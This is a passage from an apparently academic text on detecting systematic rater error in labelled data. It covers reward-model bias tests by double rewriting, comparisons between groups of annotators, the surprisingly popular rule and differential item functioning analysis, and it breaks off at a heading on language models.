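Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that did. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model gave it −7.6. The language model rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the spelling unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. When it rewrote that version to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the estimate from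 double rewrites did not.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Second, those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. A rating scale with a maximum score can break the second assumption, because polish cannot raise the score of an answer that already has 5 out of 5.

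They also applied RATE to several leading reward models. The apparent effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that the models' well-known bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. These experiments tested reward models, but the procedure can also be used with people, with one group of raters judging the first rewrite and another judging the second.

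Even with double rewriting, a change in tone can also change whether a claim is true. Rewriting a cautious text to sound confident could turn "may help with headaches" into "cures headaches". If the evidence is weak, the first claim is true and the second false, and rewriting the text back restores the true one. RATE then counts the combined effect of truth and tone as an effect of tone alone, so researchers still need experts to check both versions.

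Some researchers ask people to confirm that the rewrites are sound. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in language models that act as judges, avoids rewriting where it can. Four of its seven manipulations only attach a note to an otherwise unchanged answer. For the two that edit the prose, changing its length and its emotional tone, six computer science students compared 500 pairs to check whether the edits had made the answers worse. This check is reasonable for testing machines but circular for testing people, since raters who overrate long answers would also overrate a lengthened rewrite.

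### Tone, length and formatting since 2023

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had three people choose between the answers in 100 RATE pairs for each of five features. One answer in each pair had more of the feature and the other had less. Four reward models judged the same kinds of pairs. The table leaves out vagueness, for which the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

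| Feature | People preferred the answer with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often than people |

These raters showed no general preference for long or technical answers, and they split evenly between answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, by contrast, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it, but jargon in ordinary data comes mixed with other features that raters may like.

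The individual judgments of length are noisy. The paper's agreement measure is 100% for a unanimous panel and 67% for a two-to-one panel, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. Panels judging length averaged 71.9%. The overall preference for shorter answers is still larger than chance would easily produce. It corresponds to the longer answer winning 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner, or 34%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%.

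Evidence conflicts on how much formatting sways human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed two people 30 pairs of answers, each with one answer in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, far below the roughly 90% in the list experiment. One person chose it 14 times and the other 20, so two more raters could easily have moved the average, and the paper describes its sample as small. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

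The paper defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share, which suits its purpose of checking machines against people. But under that definition, a mistake that most human raters make cannot count as a bias.

These later experiments all measured which answer people liked better. None had people look for factual errors, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 finding about confident answers.

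### Is length irrelevant to helpfulness?

A rating change in an invariance test is evidence of rater error only if the changed feature should not affect the rating. Few people would argue that an applicant's name should affect a callback, but people who study preference data disagree about whether a response's length should affect its rating.

Bharadwaj and colleagues call a preference for longer answers a bias when the extra words add nothing of substance. But longer answers often say more. For example, an answer about cleaning a bathroom that also warns against mixing bleach with ammonia is longer and more helpful than one that doesn't. Hosking and colleagues found that raters scored longer answers higher until the answers began to repeat themselves, as we would expect if raters value information and dislike padding.

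The two sides are partly talking about different changes, because nobody can lengthen an answer and hold everything else fixed. The extra words may add information. In one illustration from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, and that exercise lowers the hormone cortisol. A reader might find these new claims useful, and a fact-checker might find one of them wrong. If the extra words add no information, they waste the reader's time, and the longer answer should score a little lower. The correct label can change in both cases, so length does not meet the condition for an invariance test of helpfulness.

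*Beyond Accuracy* describes another kind of test that fits better, the *directional expectation* test, in which the label should move in a known direction. A researcher could prepare a short answer, a padded version that repeats the same points, and an extended version with useful additions that an expert has checked. Raters should not prefer the padded version to the short one. If they see no difference and choose at random, the padded version will win half the time. If it wins 60% of the time, at least 10% of the choices are wrong, whichever answer people should prefer in the other comparisons. A preference for the extended version over the short one does not prove an error.

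Even padding can help some readers. A nervous beginner may want the same step explained twice, and good teachers do this on purpose. The target standard therefore has to specify the reader, because "helpful" may mean helpful to a beginner or to someone in a hurry. Judgments of jargon also depend on the reader. The prompt in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* asked for terminology that suits a technically proficient audience, but the raters came from an online panel, so their dislike of the result does not show what specialists such as cardiologists would have preferred.

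Whether tone should matter depends on the label. If the label is meant to record whether an answer contains a factual error, confidence should not affect it as long as the claims are the same. If it is meant to record helpfulness, confidence can matter, because a hedge can tell the reader how far to trust a claim, and a cautious statement of a well-established fact is less useful than a plain one. The 2023 result on missed factual errors is therefore stronger evidence of rater error than the higher quality scores that confident answers received in the same study.

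Before they see the results, researchers should write down which features should not matter for which labels. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a preference a bias or good judgment depending on whether they like it.

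## Comparing groups of raters

Invariance tests change the item, but a researcher can also keep the item the same and change who judges it. In American English, to table a proposal means to postpone it, while in British English it means to put it up for discussion. Suppose a summary of British council minutes wrongly describes a tabled proposal as postponed. Most American raters will accept the summary, and hiring more Americans will not reveal the error. Most British raters will reject it, so disagreement between the groups identifies the item as one to check. Groups can also differ in their incentives. Raters paid per item may skip a linked source that raters paid by the hour would open.

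The comparison takes little work if the data set already records the raters' backgrounds. But researchers can't randomly assign raters a nationality, so a gap between groups has more possible causes than a gap in a framing experiment.

### What a gap can mean

If both groups judge the same items and the target standard gives each item one right answer, the bound from framing experiments still holds, so at least one group is off by at least half the gap between the groups. If the groups judge different items or apply different standards, the gap may not involve any error.

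| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One group errs | Americans misread "tabled" | Have experts settle a sample of the disputed items |
| Both groups err, one more than the other | 80% of one group and 60% of the other believe the Great Wall claim | Have experts also settle items on which the groups agree |
| The groups apply different standards | One group marks what offends them, the other what could offend anyone | Spell out the standard and see whether the gap closes |
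| The groups saw different items | One contractor received the nastier posts | Compare only items that both groups labelled |

Two groups that judge alike can still have very different rating averages if they rate different items. Suppose both groups find 40% of gaming forum posts and 5% of news comments offensive. If gaming posts make up 80% of the first group's items and 20% of the second's, and the rest are news comments, the first group will call 33% of its items offensive and the second 12%.

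It is harder to rule out that the groups apply different standards. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had four demographic groups mark arguments in the same documents under four different guidelines, and the gaps between groups varied widely with the guideline. If a gap closes when the instructions become more precise, the groups were probably applying different standards. If it stays open, they may disagree about the facts or be ignoring the instructions.

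Another approach is to infer the rules each group seems to follow. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the groups' safety labels as sets of rules and compares the sets. In some comparisons, the rules found in only one group's model were often just another way of reaching labels both groups agreed on. A difference in rules therefore needs checking against the labels, and even a real difference doesn't show that group membership caused it.

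### Native speakers and Wikipedia comments

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared groups of crowd workers who had labelled comments from English Wikipedia. In two data sets, 2,190 workers had judged 115,864 comments for personal attacks and for aggression. In a third, 3,591 workers had judged 159,686 comments for toxicity. Each comment had about ten raters. For each of language, gender, age and education, they split the workers into two groups and kept only the comments that both groups had labelled. The table shows the percentage of labels that were positive, meaning the worker found an attack, aggression or toxicity.

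| Groups compared | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0 / 14.4 | 23.2 / 16.1 | 16.9 / 11.8 |
| Women / men | 18.7 / 16.0 | 21.4 / 17.7 | 16.4 / 12.1 |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 20.9 / 17.8 | 15.1 / 12.5 |
| No bachelor's degree / degree | 17.6 / 15.8 | 20.3 / 17.6 | 15.2 / 12.6 |

Whether raters are native speakers makes the largest difference in all three data sets. If each comment either is or isn't aggressive, at least one of the two groups is off by 3.5 points or more. Non-native speakers may miss insults that depend on idiom, or native speakers may read hostility into blunt but harmless comments.

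Liu and colleagues had no correct labels, so they used the majority vote as a substitute. They estimated each worker's sensitivity (the share of truly positive comments the worker marks) and specificity (the share of harmless comments the worker passes), and tested whether these depended on the worker's demographic groups. Age and language each had a significant effect in five of the six tests (two measures in three data sets), and gender in four. Education had no significant effect, although its raw gap on toxicity was as large as the one for age. Since the analysis considers all four attributes together, the education gap may come from attributes correlated with education.

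The majority vote is a poor substitute for the truth for comparing groups of raters. Suppose seven native speakers all give a comment one label and three non-native speakers all give it another. Scoring raters against the majority label then counts the native speakers as right and the non-native speakers as wrong, whichever group misread the comment. If one group usually has more raters, its members will look more accurate for that reason alone.

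Liu and colleagues also built GroupAnno, a model that extends Dawid and Skene's approach. It treats each worker's sensitivity and specificity as sums of an overall average, an adjustment for each group the worker belongs to, and a personal deviation. A text classifier estimates how likely each comment is to be positive, and the algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and updating the rest of the model. The group adjustments help most with workers who have labelled only a few items, because the model can use what it has learned about similar people.

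GroupAnno recovered about 92% of the true labels on simulated data, where the raters followed the model's own assumptions. Majority voting recovered 73–75%, and the best rival methods 91–92%. The researchers also tested the methods on 430 texts from transcribed meetings, for which five annotators had agreed on the right labels after discussion. GroupAnno was right on 82.5% of these, one text more than the best rivals (82.3%), and majority voting was right on 78.6%.

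The test on the Wikipedia data used only comments where more than 80% of the labels agreed, and it treated the majority label as correct. This leaves out many of the comments that divide the groups, and it cannot expose an error that all the groups share. The model also cannot detect such an error, because, as in Dawid and Skene's model, the error becomes part of the hidden class.

### Raters from different countries

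Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight data sets in which people had rated how harmful, offensive or stereotyped content was. After screening more than 1,000 candidate records, they found only these eight that reported both raters' demographics and countries. They sorted raters into cultural zones, such as the Confucian or Latin American zone, which are groups of countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey.

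Their model gives each rater a consistent tendency to rate things as more or less harmful. They asked how much of the variation in this tendency is explained by cultural zone after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

| Data set | Raters | Items | Variation between raters explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 3,500 | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 990 | 6.5% |
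| D3 | 4,300 | 4,600 | 4.8% |
| Severity | 1,400 | 66 | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 299 | 2.1% (not significant) |
| CREHate | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | 1,300 | 7,500 | 1.1% |
| DIVE | 636 | 1,000 | None |

The effect of cultural zone was statistically significant in six of the eight data sets, but it was small. Zone explained 4.6% of the variation on average, so raters from the same zone still differ a great deal. The largest figure, from CulturalFrames, is the least trustworthy because raters from each culture judged a different set of images. A gap between cultures could therefore mean that some sets contained more stereotyped images. Without CulturalFrames, the average falls to 2.7%. PRISM has a similar problem because each rater scored their own conversations with a chatbot.

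A small average effect can hide large differences between groups on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also divided countries into four quadrants by their values and looked for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. One item in D3, a dataset about offensive language, complained about the Roman Catholic Church. Among raters from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries marked it as offensive, and none of the eight from secular countries did.

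For each quadrant, the researchers calculated the probability that most of its people would find the item unsafe, assuming beforehand that every possible share was equally likely. Five unsafe votes out of five then give a probability of 98%, and none out of eight gives 0.2%. The probability that only the traditional quadrant objects is 0.984 × 0.998, or 98%. They flagged an item if this probability exceeded 50% for one quadrant, which happened for 10.9% of the items in D3 and for 11–14% in the three other large data sets that allowed the comparison. A stricter threshold of 70% reduced the overall rate to about 3%.

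Some items will be flagged by chance. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each, and people in both are evenly divided on a yes-or-no item. The 50% rule flags the item whenever the quadrants' counts of yes votes differ by at least two, which happens 22% of the time. The large data sets have 26 to 52 raters per item, which removes most chance flags on items that lean clearly one way, but not on evenly divided ones. Shuffling the raters' countries and repeating the calculation would show how many flags to expect by chance.

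Saakyan and colleagues describe a flagged item as a false negative for a rater pool that lacks the objecting quadrant. This is correct if the target standard is "unsafe to people in any of the quadrants", but a lone objecting quadrant may be wrong if the standard is "contains a false medical claim". The rate is a share of all the items compared, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of the unsafe ones.

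### When the groups agree

Finding no gap between groups is weak evidence against systematic error when the groups have much in common. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday situations, and demographic groups made similar choices. But the raters came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so a belief common to both countries would not have shown up as a difference between groups. In NLPositionality, one of the two data sets where culture had no significant effect beyond demographics, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone, so the comparison depends on roughly 15 people from other zones.

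Agreement between two groups should reassure an analyst more when the second group was more likely to avoid an error the first group might share. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first group shares an error on some kind of item. If a second group, on the same platform and with the same guideline, would avoid such an error only 10% of the time, then finding no gap between the groups lowers the 30% to 28%. If the second group has a different background and would avoid it 70% of the time, finding no gap lowers it to 11%. These figures ignore gaps that arise by chance, but they show why it is better to choose a second group for its different sources of information, as with experts, than for its age or gender.

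### Asking raters to predict other raters

Raters can also report what they expect other people to think. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked people how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others. Agreement was higher on the second question (0.66) than on the first (0.57). *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the DIVE data set, asked a similar pair of questions. Answers about "others" are hard to check, but if raters instead predict what percentage of the panel will approve an item, the analyst can compare their predictions with the votes.

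Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose the *surprisingly popular* rule, which selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most wrongly said "yes". Those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted vote for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, so the rule selected "no".

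Suppose 90% of raters approve a certain kind of claim if it is true, and 60% approve it if it is false but widely believed. The raters know these percentages and, before looking at a claim, think it is equally likely to be true or false.

- A rater who approves the claim thinks it is true with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. She predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will approve.
- A rater who rejects it thinks it is true with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. She predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

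If the claim is false, 60% approve it, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%. Approval is lower than predicted, so the rule selects "false", against the majority. If the claim is true, 90% approve it and the average prediction is 77%, so the rule selects "true". The rule works here because every prediction is a weighted average of 60% and 90%, so actual approval is below the average prediction when the claim is false and above it when the claim is true.

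A method that uses only raters' votes and confidence cannot always tell whether the majority is right. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that have opposite correct answers but produce the same votes and confidence. In both, two thirds of raters vote "yes", every "yes" voter is two-thirds sure, and every "no" voter is five-sixths sure.

The proof for yes-or-no questions assumes a very large panel of ideal reasoners. Each has some private evidence, independent of the others' once the truth is fixed, and all know how common each kind of evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Each votes according to her evidence, and the correct answer must not be unanimous. Labelling projects can violate these conditions in several ways:

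- Nobody knows the truth. If every rater believes the Great Wall claim, no minority exists for the rule to find. Prelec and colleagues promise only the best answer given the evidence that the raters hold.
- The informed minority doesn't know it is a minority. If 70% approve a false claim and predict 80% approval, while the other 30% assume that everyone knows better and predict 20%, the average prediction is 62%. Approval beats it, and the rule selects the false claim.
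- A misinformed minority considers itself specially informed. If 20% of raters think that the Moon landings were faked, and nearly everyone predicts that only 5% think so, "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer.

Small panels are also a problem for the rule. In the worked example, a panel of five using it would choose correctly 66% of the time when the claim is false and 92% when it is true, compared with 32% and 99% under majority voting. The rule is more accurate on average, but it sometimes overturns a correct majority, so it suits items where raters could plausibly share a misconception.

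Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge, the only study that used workers from Mechanical Turk. Both of these question sets had unusually many questions that tend to mislead the majority. Every capitals question asked whether the state's largest city was its capital, and the researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half. In ordinary labelling data, the majority is usually right, so the rule has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn correct labels.

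### Whether a narrower gap means less error

*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) proposes recording raters' beliefs about other people's judgments instead of the raters' own judgments. In two survey experiments with a total of 1,590 Democrats and Republicans, participants judged whether statements were arguments, then estimated how others would judge them. The two groups differed less in their estimates than in their own judgments.

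Asking both groups to estimate the same thing is likely to narrow the gap somewhat. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans call a statement an argument. If everyone predicted perfectly, both groups would report 60%, and the gap would fall from 40 points to zero without anyone changing their mind about the statement. Jakobsen and colleagues define bias as a systematic difference between the two groups, so by their definition the method would have removed all of the bias, whether or not the statement is an argument.

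Beliefs are therefore better evidence of what a population thinks than of what is true. Even so, in some of the experiments' cases beliefs were further from the population average than judgments were. When the majority is mistaken, beliefs can also be further from the truth than judgments. In the example above, 60% of raters approve the false claim, but raters predict 73% approval on average, so replacing votes with predictions would strengthen the error. The surprisingly popular rule needs both votes and predictions because it relies on the difference between them.

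Predictions can still help a small panel estimate public opinion, because one person's guess about the population contains more information than her own vote. Suppose 60% of a population would say yes. The average of n votes has an expected squared error of 0.24/n. If people's predictions are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of n predictions has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.04/n. The predictions are therefore more accurate for panels of fewer than 20 raters. Votes are more accurate for larger panels, because adding raters does not reduce the 10-point bias in the predictions.

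Only an outside standard can show whether a narrower gap between groups of raters means less error. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) had such a standard, because journalists rated the same items that liberal and conservative crowd workers rated.

| | No research | Searching for evidence | Reviewing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
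| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to do as well as two journalists | More than 54 | 7 | 14 |

Searching for evidence brought the two political groups closer to each other and to the journalists, so the narrower gap between the groups came with better judgments. Workers who reviewed evidence agreed across party lines even more than the searchers did. But individual reviewers were no closer to the journalists than individual searchers were, and it took twice as many reviewers as searchers to do as well as two journalists. This may be because people who read the same sources pick up the same mistakes, while people who search for themselves make different mistakes.

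## Differential item functioning and measurement invariance

One group of raters may flag more items than another because its members are stricter about everything, or because the groups read certain items differently. The raw gaps in the previous section combine both effects. Exam developers face the same problem when one group of pupils does worse on a question, and they separate the two explanations using *differential item functioning* (DIF) analysis.

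### From exam questions to labels

If girls do worse than boys on a physics question, the question may be unfair to girls, or the girls in the sample may have studied less physics. To find out, test developers compare girls and boys of equal ability. Under a definition that *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces to Scheuneman in 1979, an item is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Developers usually measure ability by the score on the test itself.

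In labelling, raters take the place of test-takers, and *severity*, meaning how readily a rater flags items in general, takes the place of ability. An item is like an unfair question if equally severe raters from two groups label it differently.

Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that when an item is flagged for DIF, someone needs to inspect it. The label is not necessarily wrong, since the cause may be a badly translated word, a context that one group knows better, or a second skill that the item happens to require.

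### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Suppose 100 American and 100 British raters check the same 21 summaries of council minutes and flag the ones they consider inaccurate. One summary describes a "tabled" proposal as postponed. The analyst counts how many of the other 20 summaries each rater flagged and divides the raters by this count into lenient and strict halves, each with 50 raters from each country.

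| | Americans who flag it | Americans who pass it | British who flag it | British who pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Strict raters | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the levels into a common odds ratio, where N is the number of raters at a level:

odds ratio = Σ (Americans flag × British pass / N) / Σ (Americans pass × British flag / N)

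The odds ratio is (3 + 3)/(8 + 8) = 0.375, so among equally severe raters, an American's odds of flagging the summary are 0.375 times a British rater's.

The testing industry converts this ratio to a *delta* scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives 2.3. Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer, classifies DIF as negligible below 1 and as large from 1.5 upwards if the value is also significantly above 1. This item narrowly qualifies as large. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.8, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain even with 100 raters per group.

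Matching raters on severity can change the conclusion. In this example, 40% of American and 60% of British raters flag the summary, a raw gap of 20 points. Suppose instead that 80% of the Americans are lenient and 80% of the British are strict, and that in both countries lenient raters flag the summary 20% of the time and strict raters 60%. Then 28% of American and 52% of British raters flag it. The raw gap is larger, at 24 points, but the odds ratio between American and British raters of the same severity is exactly 1, so the item shows no DIF.

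The procedure can also miss a real difference. If 10 lenient Americans and 20 lenient British raters flag the summary, but 40 strict Americans and 30 strict British raters do, the common odds ratio is again 1, although the groups' flagging rates differ by 20 percentage points at both levels. Wallin and Huang recommend logistic regression for such cases because it can include a term that lets the gap between groups change with severity.

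Matching raters on severity also works only if severity is a single trait. Suppose American raters are strict about spelling and lenient about missing facts, and British raters are the reverse. Two raters with the same number of flags may then be strict about different things, and ordinary summaries may show DIF for that reason alone. An analyst who tests 1,000 fair items at the usual 5% level should also expect about 50 to look biased by chance.

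### Models with a term for the group

Item response theory replaces the severity levels with a continuous scale. In the version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, use, the log-odds that rater i flags item j are

a_j × θ_i + d_j + γ_j × x_i

where θ_i is the rater's severity, d_j is how flaggable the item is and a_j is how strongly severity affects it. The group indicator x_i is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The term γ_j measures DIF, and e^γ_j is the odds ratio between two equally severe raters from different groups. If x is 1 for Americans, the tabled proposal has a γ of about −0.98, the logarithm of 0.375. The model also lets one group be more severe on average, so a general difference in strictness has somewhere to go besides γ.

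A set of items has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers distinguish three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same items reflect the same underlying trait in each group.
- Metric invariance: each item also depends on the trait equally strongly in each group (equal a_j).
- Scalar invariance: each item also has the same baseline in each group (equal d_j, so γ_j = 0).

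Comparing the average ratings of two groups of raters requires scalar invariance. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean kind, even configural invariance may fail, and their average helpfulness scores are not comparable.

### Some items must be assumed fair

The model estimates each group's severity from the same items that it tests for DIF. Chen and colleagues show that this leaves both the difference in average severity and the DIF effects γ_j undetermined. If any number c is added to the second group's average severity and a_j × c is subtracted from every γ_j, the predicted labels stay the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of values.

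Analysts assume that certain items, called *anchors*, are fair. Choosing the wrong anchors can badly distort the results, as Wallin and Huang show with a five-item example in which the two groups are equally severe on average and every a_j equals 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's extra severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
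| Estimated DIF if item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the wrong anchor, the three fair items look badly biased and the most biased item looks fair. The second group also appears stricter than it is.

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure has the same weakness, because the count of other flagged items serves as the anchor. If British raters also read six of the other 20 summaries differently, the analyst has matched raters on a distorted measure of severity. One remedy, *purification*, drops suspicious items from the count and repeats the analysis until the set of dropped items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that unfair items can still remain in the count at that point.

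DIF analysis cannot detect a misreading that affects every item equally. Suppose one group thinks "inaccurate" covers any omission, which raises its log-odds of flagging by 0.8 on all five items. The model will estimate that the group is more severe and that no item has DIF. This is a serious limitation in labelling, where a group may well misunderstand the whole guideline rather than a single item. Experts can help by choosing anchors whose correct labels they have checked, such as summaries with plain numerical mistakes that raters from either country should recognise.

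### Finding anchors in the data

The difference in DIF between two items can be estimated without anchors, because shifting every item's DIF by the same amount does not change it. In the five-item example, the DIF of item 5 exceeds that of item 1 by 0.8 in both rows of the table. An analyst can therefore learn that two items function differently relative to each other, but not which one has DIF.

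Other methods select the description with the least DIF overall. Chen and colleagues choose the shift c that minimises

Σ |γ_j − a_j × c|

When every a_j is 1, the best shift is the median of the DIF effects. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0, so the method recovers the true description whichever description the analyst started from. It also gives valid confidence intervals and p-values, which earlier methods that did not need known anchors did not guarantee.

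The method assumes that DIF is relatively uncommon. If all a_j are equal, having more than half the items fair is enough. If the effects were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the method would classify the three misread items as fair and the two fair items as biased. Most questions in an established exam have passed earlier reviews, so most are plausibly fair. A new batch of labelled posts has had no such review, and most of the posts could contain slang that one group misunderstands.

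*Regularisation* relies on a similar assumption. It fits a model to the labels while penalising each departure from zero DIF, which shrinks small effects to zero. The items whose estimated DIF is zero then serve as anchors.

### Looking for groups that nobody recorded

The groups that read items differently may not match any recorded characteristic. For example, raters might divide by which supervisor trained them. *Mixture models* infer the groups from the labels by estimating each rater's probability of belonging to each of several hidden classes, along with the DIF between classes.

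Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, extend this approach to graded ratings without needing to know the groups or the anchors in advance. A penalty favours solutions with few DIF effects. They advise caution if DIF affects most items, since the model then cannot reliably separate it from a difference in the trait itself. The model also does not label the classes, so someone has to work out what the raters in each class have in common. Finding two classes doesn't prove DIF, because the classes may differ only in severity.

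*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), an Italian study, found hidden groups in real annotation data. Ten annotators decided whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. One annotator said yes to 379 comments and another to 1,575, and overall agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389).

The model gives each comment a score for racism on one or more scales and assigns each annotator to exactly one scale. The fitted model has two scales, one for six annotators and one for the other four, with a correlation of 0.60 between them. Both groups include annotators who readily label comments racist and others who rarely do, so the groups differ more in which comments they label racist than in how many. Comments that divided the groups tended to contain more political terms.

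The ten annotators had similar social backgrounds, so a comparison by age or education would probably have missed this split. But the sample is small, and the model is designed to put each person in a single group. The published comparison of model fit tests whether the two scales should be correlated, not whether two scales are better than one. The labels also don't show which group, if either, recognises racism correctly.

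### An error that both groups share

If American and British raters are equally likely to believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon, the claim produces no DIF. Suppose 5 of 50 lenient raters and 10 of 50 strict raters flag it as false in each country. The odds ratio is 1 and delta is 0, as they would be for a fair item, even though 90% of the lenient raters and 80% of the strict raters are wrong.

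If two groups of raters share a misconception but one group holds it more strongly, DIF measures only the difference between them, so the error they share goes undetected.

### Hate speech and the identity of the annotator

The fullest application to labelling concerns a collection of about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, which some 10,000 annotators rated. They answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was respectful, insulting or violent, mostly on five-point scales. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combines the answers with a *many-facet Rasch model*. For neighbouring answers k − 1 and k, the model gives the log-odds of choosing the more hateful one as

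log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the hatefulness of comment n, δ_i the difficulty of question i, α_j the threshold of annotator j and τ_k the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k. Few comments call for genocide, so the question about genocide has a high δ. If θ is 1 and the other terms are 0, an annotator chooses the more hateful of the two answers 73% of the time. If α is also 1, this falls to half the time. The papers on this collection call α "severity", although annotators with a high α are less likely to give hateful ratings.

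The model estimates every annotator's threshold, so it can compare people who rated different comments, as long as enough comments overlap. In this collection, 70 reference comments had more than 200 ratings each. The researchers also used the model's fit statistics to remove annotators who seemed to give poor-quality labels. A possible drawback is that a careful annotator can also fit the model badly if she reads comments differently from the majority.

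Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the collection to test whether annotators respond differently to comments about their own race. They fitted the model separately to 19,686 ratings of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments targeting white people, then compared the thresholds of the 4,276 annotators who appeared in both sets.

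For equally hateful comments, the median Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, enough to raise a 50% probability to 59%. For the median white annotator, the odds ratio was 0.97. Annotators within each group varied widely, so the medians are weak evidence about any particular person.

Political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation were also associated with significant differences, while income and education were not. In a second analysis, which covered 55,603 ratings and eight racial categories, most groups rated comments targeting their own group as more hateful. This effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. Agreement statistics did not show this pattern, because alpha was about the same among Black annotators, among white annotators and in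 the whole pool.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think hate speech has no single correct rating. But if the standard is whether speech is hateful to the people it targets, one group of annotators may share an error. For instance, Black annotators could be recognising insults that others miss. The model can't determine whether this is happening, and its estimates depend on which annotators are in the pool, because the hatefulness scores come from the same ratings.

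A test for differential item functioning would not detect an attitude that all the annotators share. Adding the same number to every comment's score and every annotator's threshold leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If everyone excused insults to white people to the same degree, the model could fit their ratings by giving those comments lower hatefulness scores.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses a related design to look for a cause of differences between annotators. Its researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to the items mentioning each of eight social groups, giving each annotator eight scores for the tendency to detect hate. They then examined how these scores relate to the annotator's stereotypes about each group. Measuring stereotypes directly can explain more than a demographic label, because people of the same race or age may hold quite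 different stereotypes.

### Language models as the second group

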